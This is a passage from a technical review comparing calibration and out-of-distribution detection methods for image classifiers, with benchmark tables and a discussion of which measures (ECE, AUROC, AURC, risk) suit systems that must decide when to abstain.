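Their detection experiment doesn't include these three techniques, so the good results for focal loss don't show how it affects AUROC. Mixup's effect may depend heavily on the detection score. On the mixup network that Szyc and colleagues tested, maximum softmax probability worked well, but energy did worse than guessing.

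### Stochastic masking and early anchoring

MaC-Cal, a method from Ni and colleagues, first trains the whole network as usual. It then freezes the part that computes the features and replaces the output layer with a new two-layer classifier. While training this classifier, it repeatedly switches off a random selection of the classifier's weights. The share it keeps depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy on the training images.

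They compared MaC-Cal with four other methods that change how the last layers are trained. PLP freezes layers one after another during training. TST retrains the last layers after freezing the rest, and VTST adds a probabilistic layer to this. BalCAL combines a fixed classifier with a trained one. In the table, ECE is the average over four networks, and AUROC is the average over two OOD sets, SVHN and the other CIFAR dataset:

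| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.97 | 88.07 | 15.00 | 78.66 |
| PLP | 3.03 | 91.53 | 9.19 | 77.29 |
| TST | 4.28 | 87.24 | 12.35 | 78.41 |
| VTST | 4.34 | 83.54 | 8.14 | 78.50 |
| BalCAL | 1.44 | 88.85 | 3.34 | 78.95 |
| MaC-Cal | 1.05 | 88.91 | 2.26 | 79.05 |

On CIFAR-10, three of the five methods improved both ECE and AUROC, and the other two worsened both. On CIFAR-100, all five improved ECE, but three worsened AUROC. The size of the changes doesn't match well either, since PLP improved detection on CIFAR-10 by far the most but had only the third-lowest ECE there.

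MaC-Cal's gains in AUROC, 0.84 and 0.39 points, are too small to count as evidence of better detection. Ni and colleagues used a single training seed, and both gains are smaller than the standard deviation between seeds that Szyc and colleagues found for maximum softmax probability. The more reliable result is that MaC-Cal cut ECE by about three quarters or more without noticeably harming detection. MaC-Cal leaves the features unchanged, so a detector that uses only those features, such as the Mahalanobis distance, would have the same AUROC before and after calibration.

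Xie and colleagues start from the observation that networks are often best calibrated partway through training. Later, they gain a little accuracy but become confident even about images they used to find difficult. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves a copy of the network at an early stage, for example after 60 of 200 passes through the CIFAR training set, and uses it as an anchor. The training loss then becomes

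loss = log loss + α · KL(p_early ‖ p) + β · KL(q ‖ p)

where p is the network's current prediction and p_early the saved copy's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, with the same formula as regret in the previous section. The probabilities q come from comparing an image's early features with the average early features of each class. Both penalties discourage the network from becoming much more confident about an image than the early copy was.

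These are their ECE results for ResNet-50 and their AUROC results for four dataset pairs. MbLS is a form of label smoothing that only limits how far apart the logits can be:

| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | AUROC against Tiny ImageNet | AUROC against CIFAR-100 | ECE, Tiny ImageNet | AUROC against CIFAR-10 | AUROC against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.36 | 88.41 | 87.41 | 5.54 | 85.01 | 83.61 |
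| MbLS | 3.51 | 88.97 | 87.37 | 1.42 | 81.57 | 80.16 |
| BalCAL | 2.46 | 87.43 | 86.67 | 1.48 | 83.34 | 82.32 |
| PLP | 2.35 | 88.95 | 88.24 | 2.07 | 80.94 | 80.37 |
| MaC-Cal | 0.83 | 89.02 | 88.56 | 1.44 | 83.27 | 82.29 |
| EUA-Cal | 0.54 | 89.32 | 89.16 | 1.38 | 86.45 | 84.75 |

The first two AUROC columns are for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the last two are for networks trained on Tiny ImageNet.

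EUA-Cal had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC in every column, so a trade-off isn't inevitable, but it was common among the other four methods. With Tiny ImageNet as the training set, all four lowered ECE by more than 60% but also lowered AUROC by 1.3 to 4.1 points. Across the whole table, ECE improved in 18 of the 20 comparisons with ordinary training, and AUROC rose in 8 of those 18 and fell in 10.

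Results for a paper's own method may also be too favourable, because the method's designers choose the datasets and settings. MaC-Cal improved both measures on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet in the paper that introduced it. When Xie and colleagues tested it, it again improved both measures on CIFAR-10 but lowered AUROC by more than a point on Tiny ImageNet.

### Temperature scaling and COG

Temperature scaling gives the clearest comparison because it doesn't change the network's weights or accuracy. Kalampalikis and colleagues fitted a temperature to each of their ordinary networks and measured AUROC again. They also tested their own method, COG, which builds calibration into training. Its simplest version makes the output layer learn 20 to 1,000 times more slowly than the rest of the network and needs no extra weights or separate calibration images.

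The next table uses root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them and takes the square root at the end. It therefore gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. These results use 15 bins:

| Network and training set | Error, ordinary | Error, temperature | Error, COG | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, temperature | AUROC, COG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
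| ResNet-101, SVHN | 5.57 | 3.89 | 2.16 | 94.78 | 95.33 | 96.60 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 9.65 | 7.58 | 7.27 | 83.97 | 85.09 | 87.00 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 28.27 | 21.07 | 9.39 | 71.92 | 73.23 | 68.50 |
| Wide ResNet, SVHN | 5.89 | 4.49 | 1.76 | 93.26 | 93.81 | 96.11 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 8.91 | 7.10 | 5.93 | 87.00 | 87.63 | 85.11 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 25.02 | 17.62 | 8.99 | 70.66 | 72.34 | 70.20 |

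Temperature scaling improved both calibration and detection in all six cases, raising AUROC by 0.5 to 1.7 points. These gains are more convincing than equal gains between separately trained networks, because each comparison uses the same networks before and after scaling.

One possible reason is that a higher temperature makes confidence depend more on the distant classes, which helped detection in the ODIN experiments. Rounding may also contribute, because a higher temperature can separate images whose confidences were all rounded to 1. Neither reason implies that the best temperature for detection is also best for calibration.

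Temperature scaling also worked less well here than usual. It lowered the ordinary ECE of ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100 only from 26.56 to 18.88, whereas Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a similar network by more than 90%. The fitted temperatures were probably not optimal, and better ones might have changed AUROC by a different amount.

COG improved calibration more than temperature scaling did, but its effect on detection was inconsistent. For ResNet-101, it lowered ordinary ECE from 3.26 to 1.14 on SVHN, from 7.38 to 5.32 on CIFAR-10 and from 26.56 to 8.00 on CIFAR-100. Detection improved on SVHN and CIFAR-10 but got worse on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose by three points for ResNet-101 but fell by two for the Wide ResNet.

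COG also differs from ordinary training in more than how fast the output layer learns. It used a learning rate for the rest of the network at least ten times as high as that of the ordinary networks, and cut it to a tenth every ten passes through the data. The ordinary ResNet-101 was also weak, classifying only 65% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 78% for the one that Xie and colleagues trained. Some of COG's benefit may therefore come from better training in general.

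Matrix scaling, a more flexible alternative to temperature scaling that multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix, can improve both ECE and AUROC or worsen both. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the ECE of ResNet-101 from 7.38 to 0.73 and raised AUROC from 83.97 to 86.86. On CIFAR-100, where the matrix has 10,000 entries, the fitting failed. ECE rose to 50.18, AUROC fell to 58.23, and accuracy dropped from 65% to 46%.

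### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure approaches the problem from the other side by training a network specifically for detection. It works as follows:

1. Collect a set of auxiliary outliers, images that show none of the known classes. They should not come from the classes in the OOD test sets either.
2. At each training step, draw a batch of familiar images and a batch of outliers.
3. Calculate the ordinary log loss on the familiar images. On the outliers, penalise the network for any departure from equal probabilities for all classes.
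4. Add the two parts, with a weight α on the second, and update the network.

The training loss is

loss = average over familiar images of −log p_y(x) + α · average over outliers of KL(uniform ‖ p(x))

where p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class. At test time, the network needs no outliers, and its ordinary confidence can serve as the detection score.

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, compared outlier exposure with ordinary training on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, using a small ResNet. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of the ImageNet classes, and the other 800 supplied its outliers:

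| Training set | Near-OOD AUROC, ordinary | Near-OOD AUROC, exposure | Far-OOD AUROC, ordinary | Far-OOD AUROC, exposure | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 94.82 | 90.73 | 96.00 | 95.06 | 94.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 88.30 | 77.76 | 81.41 | 77.25 | 76.84 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 84.51 | 90.13 | 88.21 | 86.37 | 85.78 |

The gains of 3.65 to 8.03 points on the CIFAR datasets are larger than most of those from the calibration methods above. But the outliers for CIFAR came from Tiny ImageNet classes, and one of the two near-OOD test sets consists of other Tiny ImageNet classes. This resemblance may explain part of the gains, as Zhang and colleagues' warning about outlier exposure suggests. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure improved near-OOD detection only slightly and worsened far-OOD detection.

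Wan and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration. The loss itself shows what to expect, though. Let r(x) be how common an image is among the outliers divided by how common it is among the familiar images, and let P(k | x) be the true probability of class k for a familiar image. For each image, the total loss is smallest when the network outputs

p_k(x) = (1 − w) · P(k | x) + w / K, with w = α · r(x) / (1 + α · r(x))

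An ideal network trained this way therefore mixes the correct class probabilities with equal probabilities, and the weight w on the equal probabilities grows as the image becomes more typical of the outliers. With ten classes, α = 0.5 and a correct confidence of 0.95, the network's confidence would be 0.91 at r = 0.1, 0.67 at r = 1 and 0.24 at r = 10. This helps detection if the foreign images the network receives in use resemble the outliers.

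On familiar images alone, however, such a network is underconfident, by four points at r = 0.1. Its confidence is closer to correct if calibration is measured on foreign images too, with every answer on them counted as wrong. Apart from the small term w/K, it equals the calibrated confidence for a mixture in which a share α / (1 + α) of the images are foreign, or one third for α = 0.5. If foreign images are much rarer than that, outlier exposure lowers confidence too much.

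Real networks usually start out overconfident, so outlier exposure could still lower their ECE on familiar images by making them less confident overall. It could also make them underconfident, as happened on several tasks when Roschewitz and colleagues used textures to help fit a temperature. That experiment changed only the temperature, so it is indirect evidence about the effect of training the whole network with outliers.

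Wan and colleagues argue that equal targets also discard useful information. A school bus resembles a truck more than a cat, even if none of the known classes is correct. Their method, AOE, replaces the equal targets with the network's own predictions, softened by a temperature learned during training. AOE improved AUROC on all three datasets, for example from 81.41 to 86.04 on the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100.

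They also tried fixed temperatures of 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 for these targets. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, AUROC was 94.94, 95.07 and 94.93, close to the 94.82 from equal targets. On the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, it was between 83.60 and 85.48, but varied by several points between training runs. These temperatures soften only the targets for the outliers during training, so the results don't show whether rescaling the outputs of a finished network, as temperature scaling does, improves detection.

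### Tighter feature clusters

CenterLoss changes the features rather than the confidences. It adds a penalty to the training loss for the squared distance between an image's features and the centre of its class, so each class forms a tighter cluster. This might make out-of-distribution images easier to detect.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found the opposite. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had an average AUROC of 93.66 with CenterLoss and 94.83 without it, although CenterLoss improved accuracy. The OOD sets were SVHN, 50 classes of CIFAR-100 that don't resemble those of CIFAR-10, and random noise. Ray attributes the lower AUROC to tighter clusters, which also reduce the space between classes and distort the covariance matrix used for the Mahalanobis distance. Feature collapse could also contribute, if the network maps OOD images into the same clusters as in-distribution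 ones.

The 1.2-point difference is small compared with the variation between seeds that Szyc and colleagues found for feature scores. However, Ray's detector is more elaborate and may be more stable. It takes features from an early and a late layer, scales them to the same length and computes their Mahalanobis distance. A small additional network, the "calibration head", then combines this distance with two other scores to estimate the probability that an image is familiar.

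This is calibration of the OOD probability, not of the classifier's confidence, so a good result wouldn't mean that the classifier has a low ECE. The additional network was also trained on 5,000 SVHN images, so SVHN is no longer new to the detector, even though Ray tested it on different SVHN images. That gives the detector an advantage over the methods it was compared with, such as an ensemble with an AUROC of 88.27.

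### Does accuracy explain the pattern?

A change that makes a network more accurate could improve both calibration and detection, even if the two have no direct link. Some results fit this explanation. When Xie and colleagues trained on Tiny ImageNet, PLP and MaC-Cal each lowered accuracy by more than three points and also lowered AUROC, while EUA-Cal raised accuracy by 0.9 points and improved AUROC. The failure of matrix scaling on CIFAR-100 is an extreme case.

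In other results, detection did not rise and fall with accuracy. BalCAL raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by 0.8 points, but its AUROC fell on both dataset pairs. Label smoothing changed the accuracy of ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 by less than half a point but lowered AUROC by 12 points. For the same type of network on CIFAR-100, COG raised accuracy from 65% to 70% and improved calibration, but detection got worse. Temperature scaling improved both calibration and detection without changing accuracy.

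A better explanation is that most of these calibration methods lower confidence, and ECE measures the effect only on familiar images. Detection can improve if confidence falls further on foreign images than on familiar ones, because the two groups move apart, and can worsen if it falls less. Suppose an overconfident network has a confidence of 0.97 on every familiar image but is right on 90% of them, and has a confidence of 0.93 on every foreign image. Lowering the familiar confidence to 0.90 reduces ECE from 7 to 0. AUROC stays at 100 if the foreign confidence falls to 0.80, but drops to 0 if it falls only to 0.91.

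This may also be why several methods improved detection on CIFAR-10 but not on Tiny ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet networks misclassified more than a third of their familiar images, so good calibration required low confidence on many of them. That makes those images harder to tell from foreign ones by confidence alone. To check this, we would need the confidences on both groups before and after each change, since ECE and AUROC values don't show which group's confidence shifted.

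## Which measure suits a system that must decide when to abstain?

A classifier should abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong, whether the input is foreign (from outside the training distribution) or familiar but hard. AUROC on a dataset pair measures only how well a detector separates foreign inputs from familiar ones. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of familiar images, and one input in ten is foreign. Out of 10,000 inputs, a detector with an AUROC of 1 can reject all 1,000 foreign ones and accept all 9,000 familiar ones, but the classifier still gets 900 of those wrong, or one answer in ten. If only one input in 1,000 is foreign, the detector prevents 10 of the 1,009 wrong answers the classifier would give without it.

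A detector can also reject inputs that the model would classify correctly. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) bases OOD detection on the assumption that a model can't make correct predictions outside its training set. This holds when a CIFAR-10 classifier receives house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, but the classifier can still recognize a blurry dog. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested two classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. A convolutional network classified 72.8% of them correctly, and a vision transformer 93.2%. A detector that flagged every corrupted image would have discarded all of those correct answers.

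### One test for every kind of failure

Jaeger and colleagues argue that researchers who work on OOD detection, on finding misclassified images, on selective classification (letting a classifier decline to answer) and on predictive uncertainty all want to stop classifiers from failing silently. They see three problems in how these groups test their methods:

1. Each group has its own measures, which often exclude the other groups' methods. Log loss, for example, works only for probabilities. Correctness AUROC works for any score but ignores accuracy, so a training method that causes extra mistakes can score better if those mistakes are easy to spot.
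2. Most tests cover few causes of failure. OOD researchers test almost exclusively on new classes, and the other groups mostly on ordinary test images. Few of them use corrupted images or unfamiliar breeds of a known animal.
3. Many OOD researchers say they want to catch a classifier's mistakes, but they test whether a detector can tell two datasets apart.

Their remedy is to mark every answer as right or wrong and to judge all methods by the risk–coverage curve. For a given threshold on the confidence score:

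coverage = accepted inputs / all inputs

risk = wrong accepted answers / all accepted answers

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold falls. AURC is the area under this curve, so lower is better. Suppose four answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Risk is 0 at coverages of 1/4 and 1/2, rises to 1/3 at a coverage of 3/4, and falls to 1/4 when the system accepts all four answers. Joining these points with straight lines gives an AURC of 0.115. If the wrong answer were last, the AURC would be 0.031.

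AURC combines accuracy with the quality of the ranking. For a classifier with accuracy a, a random order has an AURC of 1 − a on average, and a perfect order on a large test set has

AURC = (1 − a) + a · log a

A classifier that is 98% accurate and ranks its answers at random has an AURC of 0.020, slightly better than the 0.021 of one that is 80% accurate and ranks them perfectly. Correctness AUROC would be 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. Which classifier is better in practice depends on coverage. The second makes no mistakes if the system answers at most 80% of inputs, but ten times as many as the first if it answers everything. Jaeger and colleagues accept that some applications may call for a single point on the curve instead of the whole area.

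AURC also weights the most confident answers heavily, because a mistake there raises the risk at every coverage. With 10,000 images, a mistake on the most confident prediction adds about 14 times as much to AURC as a mistake on the 5,000th most confident. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) concludes that AURC fails key requirements for comparing such systems and proposes AUGRC instead.

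### Does anything beat softmax confidence?

Jaeger and colleagues compared twelve confidence scores on convolutional networks and nine on vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet. They used six training sets, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides, and tested on ordinary images, corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and new classes. These are some of their results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with AURC multiplied by 1,000:

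| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 1.27 | 1.48 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 9.77 | 10.4 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 192 | 192 | 185 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 404 | 401 | 410 |
| CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | 208 | 205 | 185 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best of the three scores on two of the three mixtures with new classes, but the worst on ordinary and corrupted images. The AURC values for SVHN are high because about three quarters of the images in that mixture are out-of-distribution. Even a perfect ranking of the images would have an AURC just under 400, so all three scores are close to the lowest possible value.

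Their main finding is that no published method beat softmax confidence across the whole range of tests, whether that confidence came from a single pass or was averaged over dropout passes. Methods designed for OOD detection helped mainly when the foreign images came from a very different dataset. Softmax confidence wasn't best in every test. ConfidNet, which adds a network to estimate the probability of the correct class, halved the AURC of single-pass softmax on the ordinary tissue slides, from 10.1 to 5.04, but more than doubled it on wildlife photographs, from 62.3 to 143.

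The tests with new classes also exclude familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, which Jaeger and colleagues removed to keep the focus on foreign images. These rows therefore don't measure how a score handles both kinds of failure at once.

Numerical precision affected the softmax results more than many choices of method. When the vision transformer's logits for CIFAR-10 were stored with the usual 32 bits, rounding affected the confidence of 82% of the images, and correctness AUROC was 85.9. With 64 bits, it was 94.9. A new score that beats 32-bit softmax on such a network may do so only because rounding lowered the softmax result.

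They treat calibration as a separate task, because choosing a threshold requires only a score that ranks answers well. You can sort labelled validation images by any score and pick the threshold at which, say, 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. In their test on CIFAR-100, a threshold chosen for a 15% error rate gave close to that rate on ordinary test images, but not reliably on corrupted ones. Improving calibration may not improve the ranking. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Zhu and colleagues (2023) which found that calibration methods are mostly useless or harmful for predicting failures.

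### When foreign inputs and familiar errors both count

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, study a system that receives familiar and foreign inputs together and should reject every input it can't answer correctly. They assign these costs to accepted inputs:

| Accepted input | Cost |
|---|---|
| familiar, right answer | 0 |
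| familiar, wrong answer | β |
| foreign | 1 − β |

β is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses, and the risk is the average cost of an accepted input. Suppose two detectors each accept 1,000 inputs. The first lets through 60 familiar errors and 40 foreign inputs, and the second 90 and 20. With β = 0.5, the first has the lower risk, at 0.050 against 0.055. With β = 0.2, foreign inputs cost four times as much as familiar errors, and the second is better, at 0.034 against 0.044.

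OOD detection and this task treat misclassified familiar images in opposite ways. A detector can raise its ordinary AUROC by giving these images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones, because both count as familiar. That makes it worse at abstaining. Xia and Bouganis therefore compared correctly classified images with each of the two groups to reject. They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes five times and tested it on nine OOD sets:

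| Score | AUROC, familiar errors | Mean AUROC, foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.41 | 91.00 |
| Softmax entropy | 90.07 | 91.81 |
| Energy | 82.05 | 92.06 |
| ViM | 80.62 | 92.34 |
| Residual | 47.59 | 58.45 |

Residual is the part of ViM that uses only the features. Energy beat softmax confidence by about one point at detecting unfamiliar images but was eight points worse at finding errors on familiar images. Its lead came mainly from medical images, textures and noise. On new classes that resemble the known ones, its AUROC was 81.96, compared with 85.59 for softmax confidence.

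The AUROC for the combined task is an average of the two columns, weighted by the number of misclassified familiar images and the number of foreign images. The classifier got 19% of familiar images wrong, so energy scores higher than softmax confidence on this measure only if about 60% or more of all inputs are foreign, and few systems receive that many.

Xia and Bouganis also propose a combined score, SIRC (softmax information retaining combination). It takes a softmax score S₁, such as confidence, and a feature score S₂ that is lower for foreign images:

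SIRC = −(S₁max − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b · (S₂ − a)))

S₁max is the highest possible value of S₁, which is 1 when S₁ is confidence. The constants are a = μ − 3σ and b = 1/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of S₂ on familiar images only. A higher result means a more trustworthy answer.

For an image with a confidence of 0.9 and a typical S₂, the second factor is 1.05 and SIRC is −0.105, so SIRC depends almost entirely on confidence. If S₂ is three standard deviations below average, the factor is 2 and SIRC is −0.2, the same as for an image with a typical S₂ and a confidence of 0.81. At six standard deviations below average, SIRC is −2.1, lower than for any image with a typical S₂.

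Combining softmax entropy with Residual in this way raised the mean AUROC on foreign images from 91.81 to 93.36 and lowered the AUROC for familiar errors by less than 0.2 points. Residual is a poor detector on its own, but it detects some foreign images that entropy misses. SIRC is weak when a foreign image gets a confidence very close to 1, because the first factor is then almost zero. At a confidence of 0.9999, an image with an S₂ six standard deviations below average still scores as high as a typical image with a confidence of 0.998.

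Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give each of the two scores its own threshold and let the system answer only if an image passes both. They measure the result by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of familiar images that the system accepts and classifies correctly. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, softmax confidence alone had an F1 of 67.42 with near-OOD images and 57.03 with far-OOD images. Adding the best second score raised these to 67.67 and 59.16.

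This measure uses the best pair of thresholds for the test images, so two thresholds can't do worse than one. In a more realistic check, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set and tested them with MNIST. F1 was 26.0 with both scores, and 24.4 and 24.9 with each score alone. Thresholds chosen for MNIST would have given 31.9, so choosing them on CIFAR-10 lowered F1 by 5.9 points, more than the 1.1 to 1.6 points gained by adding a second score.

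In theory, the best rule adds the two reasons for rejecting an image. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that it has this form:

reject if A · (1 − c(x)) + B · r(x) > C

c(x) is the true probability of the most likely class if the image is in-distribution, and r(x) is again the likelihood ratio p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x). A, B and C depend on the costs, the share of OOD inputs and how many inputs the system may reject. Only c(x) matters if B is 0, and only r(x) matters if A is 0, as in pure OOD detection.

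With A = 0.8 and B = C = 0.1, the system should reject an image with a c(x) of 0.95 if r(x) is above 0.6, one with a c(x) of 0.88 if r(x) is above 0.04, and one with a c(x) of 0.80 whatever its r(x). No threshold on c(x) or r(x) alone gives these decisions. The rule adds the two quantities, so it needs their actual values, not only how they rank the images. Calibration therefore matters for this rule, though it doesn't for a threshold on one score.

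### Turning a detection score into a probability

Bayes' rule converts a detection score into the probability that an input is foreign. Let Λ be how common a score is among foreign inputs divided by how common it is among familiar ones, and π the share of all inputs that are foreign. Then:

P(foreign | score) = Λ · π / (Λ · π + 1 − π)

You can estimate Λ from histograms of the score on the two test sets. If a detector already gives calibrated probabilities on a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and foreign images, Λ is p / (1 − p), where p is the stated probability. For a score with Λ = 18, the result depends heavily on π:

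| Share of foreign inputs | Probability that this input is foreign |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.018 |

A probability of 0.95 from a benchmark with equal numbers of foreign and familiar inputs is therefore about 50 times too high for a system in which one input in 1,000 is foreign. AUROC does not reveal this error. In the earlier example, only 1.8% of alarms were real because foreign inputs were rare, even though the detector was 18 times as likely to flag a foreign input as a familiar one.

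The converted probability can guide a decision once you know how much harm each kind of error does. If 1 in 1,000 inputs is foreign and the likelihood ratio Λ is 18, the input is still about 55 times as likely to be familiar as foreign. Rejecting it is the better choice only if accepting a foreign input does more than about 55 times as much harm as rejecting a familiar one.

Both numbers in the formula are hard to obtain. Xia and Bouganis note that operators don't control the share of foreign inputs and probably know little about it. Λ depends on the foreign images used to estimate it, so a value from SVHN may be wrong for other foreign inputs. It is safer to calculate the probability for several plausible shares and check whether the decision changes.

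### The case for separate measures

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that no single uncertainty measure suits every task. They split total uncertainty into ambiguity and disagreement, as described earlier for ensembles and dropout, but do so for several loss functions. With log loss, the disagreement is mutual information. With zero-one loss, which counts only wrong labels, the disagreement is above zero only if some predictions favour a different class from the average prediction. If two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and "dog" the rest, the mutual information is 0.06, but the zero-one disagreement is 0 because both favour "cat".

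They compared these measures on three tasks:

- For selective prediction, they prove that the best order is by expected loss, and the natural estimate of it is total uncertainty for the loss that the task uses. If the task counts wrong labels, this is one minus the largest averaged probability.
- For OOD detection with CIFAR-10 as the training set, mutual information was the best of three disagreement measures. With an ensemble and SVHN as the OOD set, its AUROC was 87.2, compared with 86.8 for the Brier version and 77.6 for the zero-one version.
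- For active learning, choosing images by zero-one disagreement gave the lowest error for a given number of labels. Labelling an image is less useful if all the predictions already favour the same class.

The proof for selective prediction fits the results of Jaeger and colleagues, since one minus the largest averaged probability ranks inputs in the reverse order of softmax confidence. The proof assumes that the estimated uncertainty matches the expected loss, which can fail on unfamiliar images. The evidence on OOD detection is narrower. The main comparison covers only measures of disagreement, so it doesn't show that mutual information beats total uncertainty or a feature score. Hofman and colleagues also warn that the best measure could change with other OOD sets.

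*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes selective calibration, in which a system abstains when its stated confidence is unreliable, rather than when its answer is likely to be wrong. The system can still answer with a confidence of 0.6 if about 60% of its answers at that confidence are right. This suits a doctor who will weigh the confidence against other evidence, but AURC would penalise the system for the 40% that are wrong.

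The two positions are compatible. Jaeger and colleagues want one test for methods whose purpose is to catch wrong answers, and Hofman and colleagues want the measure to match the purpose. Separate measures also help find the cause of a poor AURC. A system that accepts too many foreign inputs may need a better detector, while errors on familiar inputs may call for a better classifier. For a system that must decide when to abstain, the choice should rest on risk over a realistic mixture of inputs, and AUROC and ECE can help explain the result.

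| Decision | Measure | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Should the system answer this input? | risk at the planned coverage, or AURC if the coverage is undecided | ordinary, shifted and foreign inputs in realistic shares |
| Does this input come from a new source? | AUROC to compare detectors, then FPR95 and precision | foreign inputs like those expected, and their likely share |
| How far can a person trust the stated confidence? | ECE together with log loss | labelled images like those in use |
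| How likely is this input to be foreign? | calibration of the OOD probability | the share of foreign inputs in use |
| Which image should someone label next? | accuracy for a given number of labels | repeated rounds of labelling and training |
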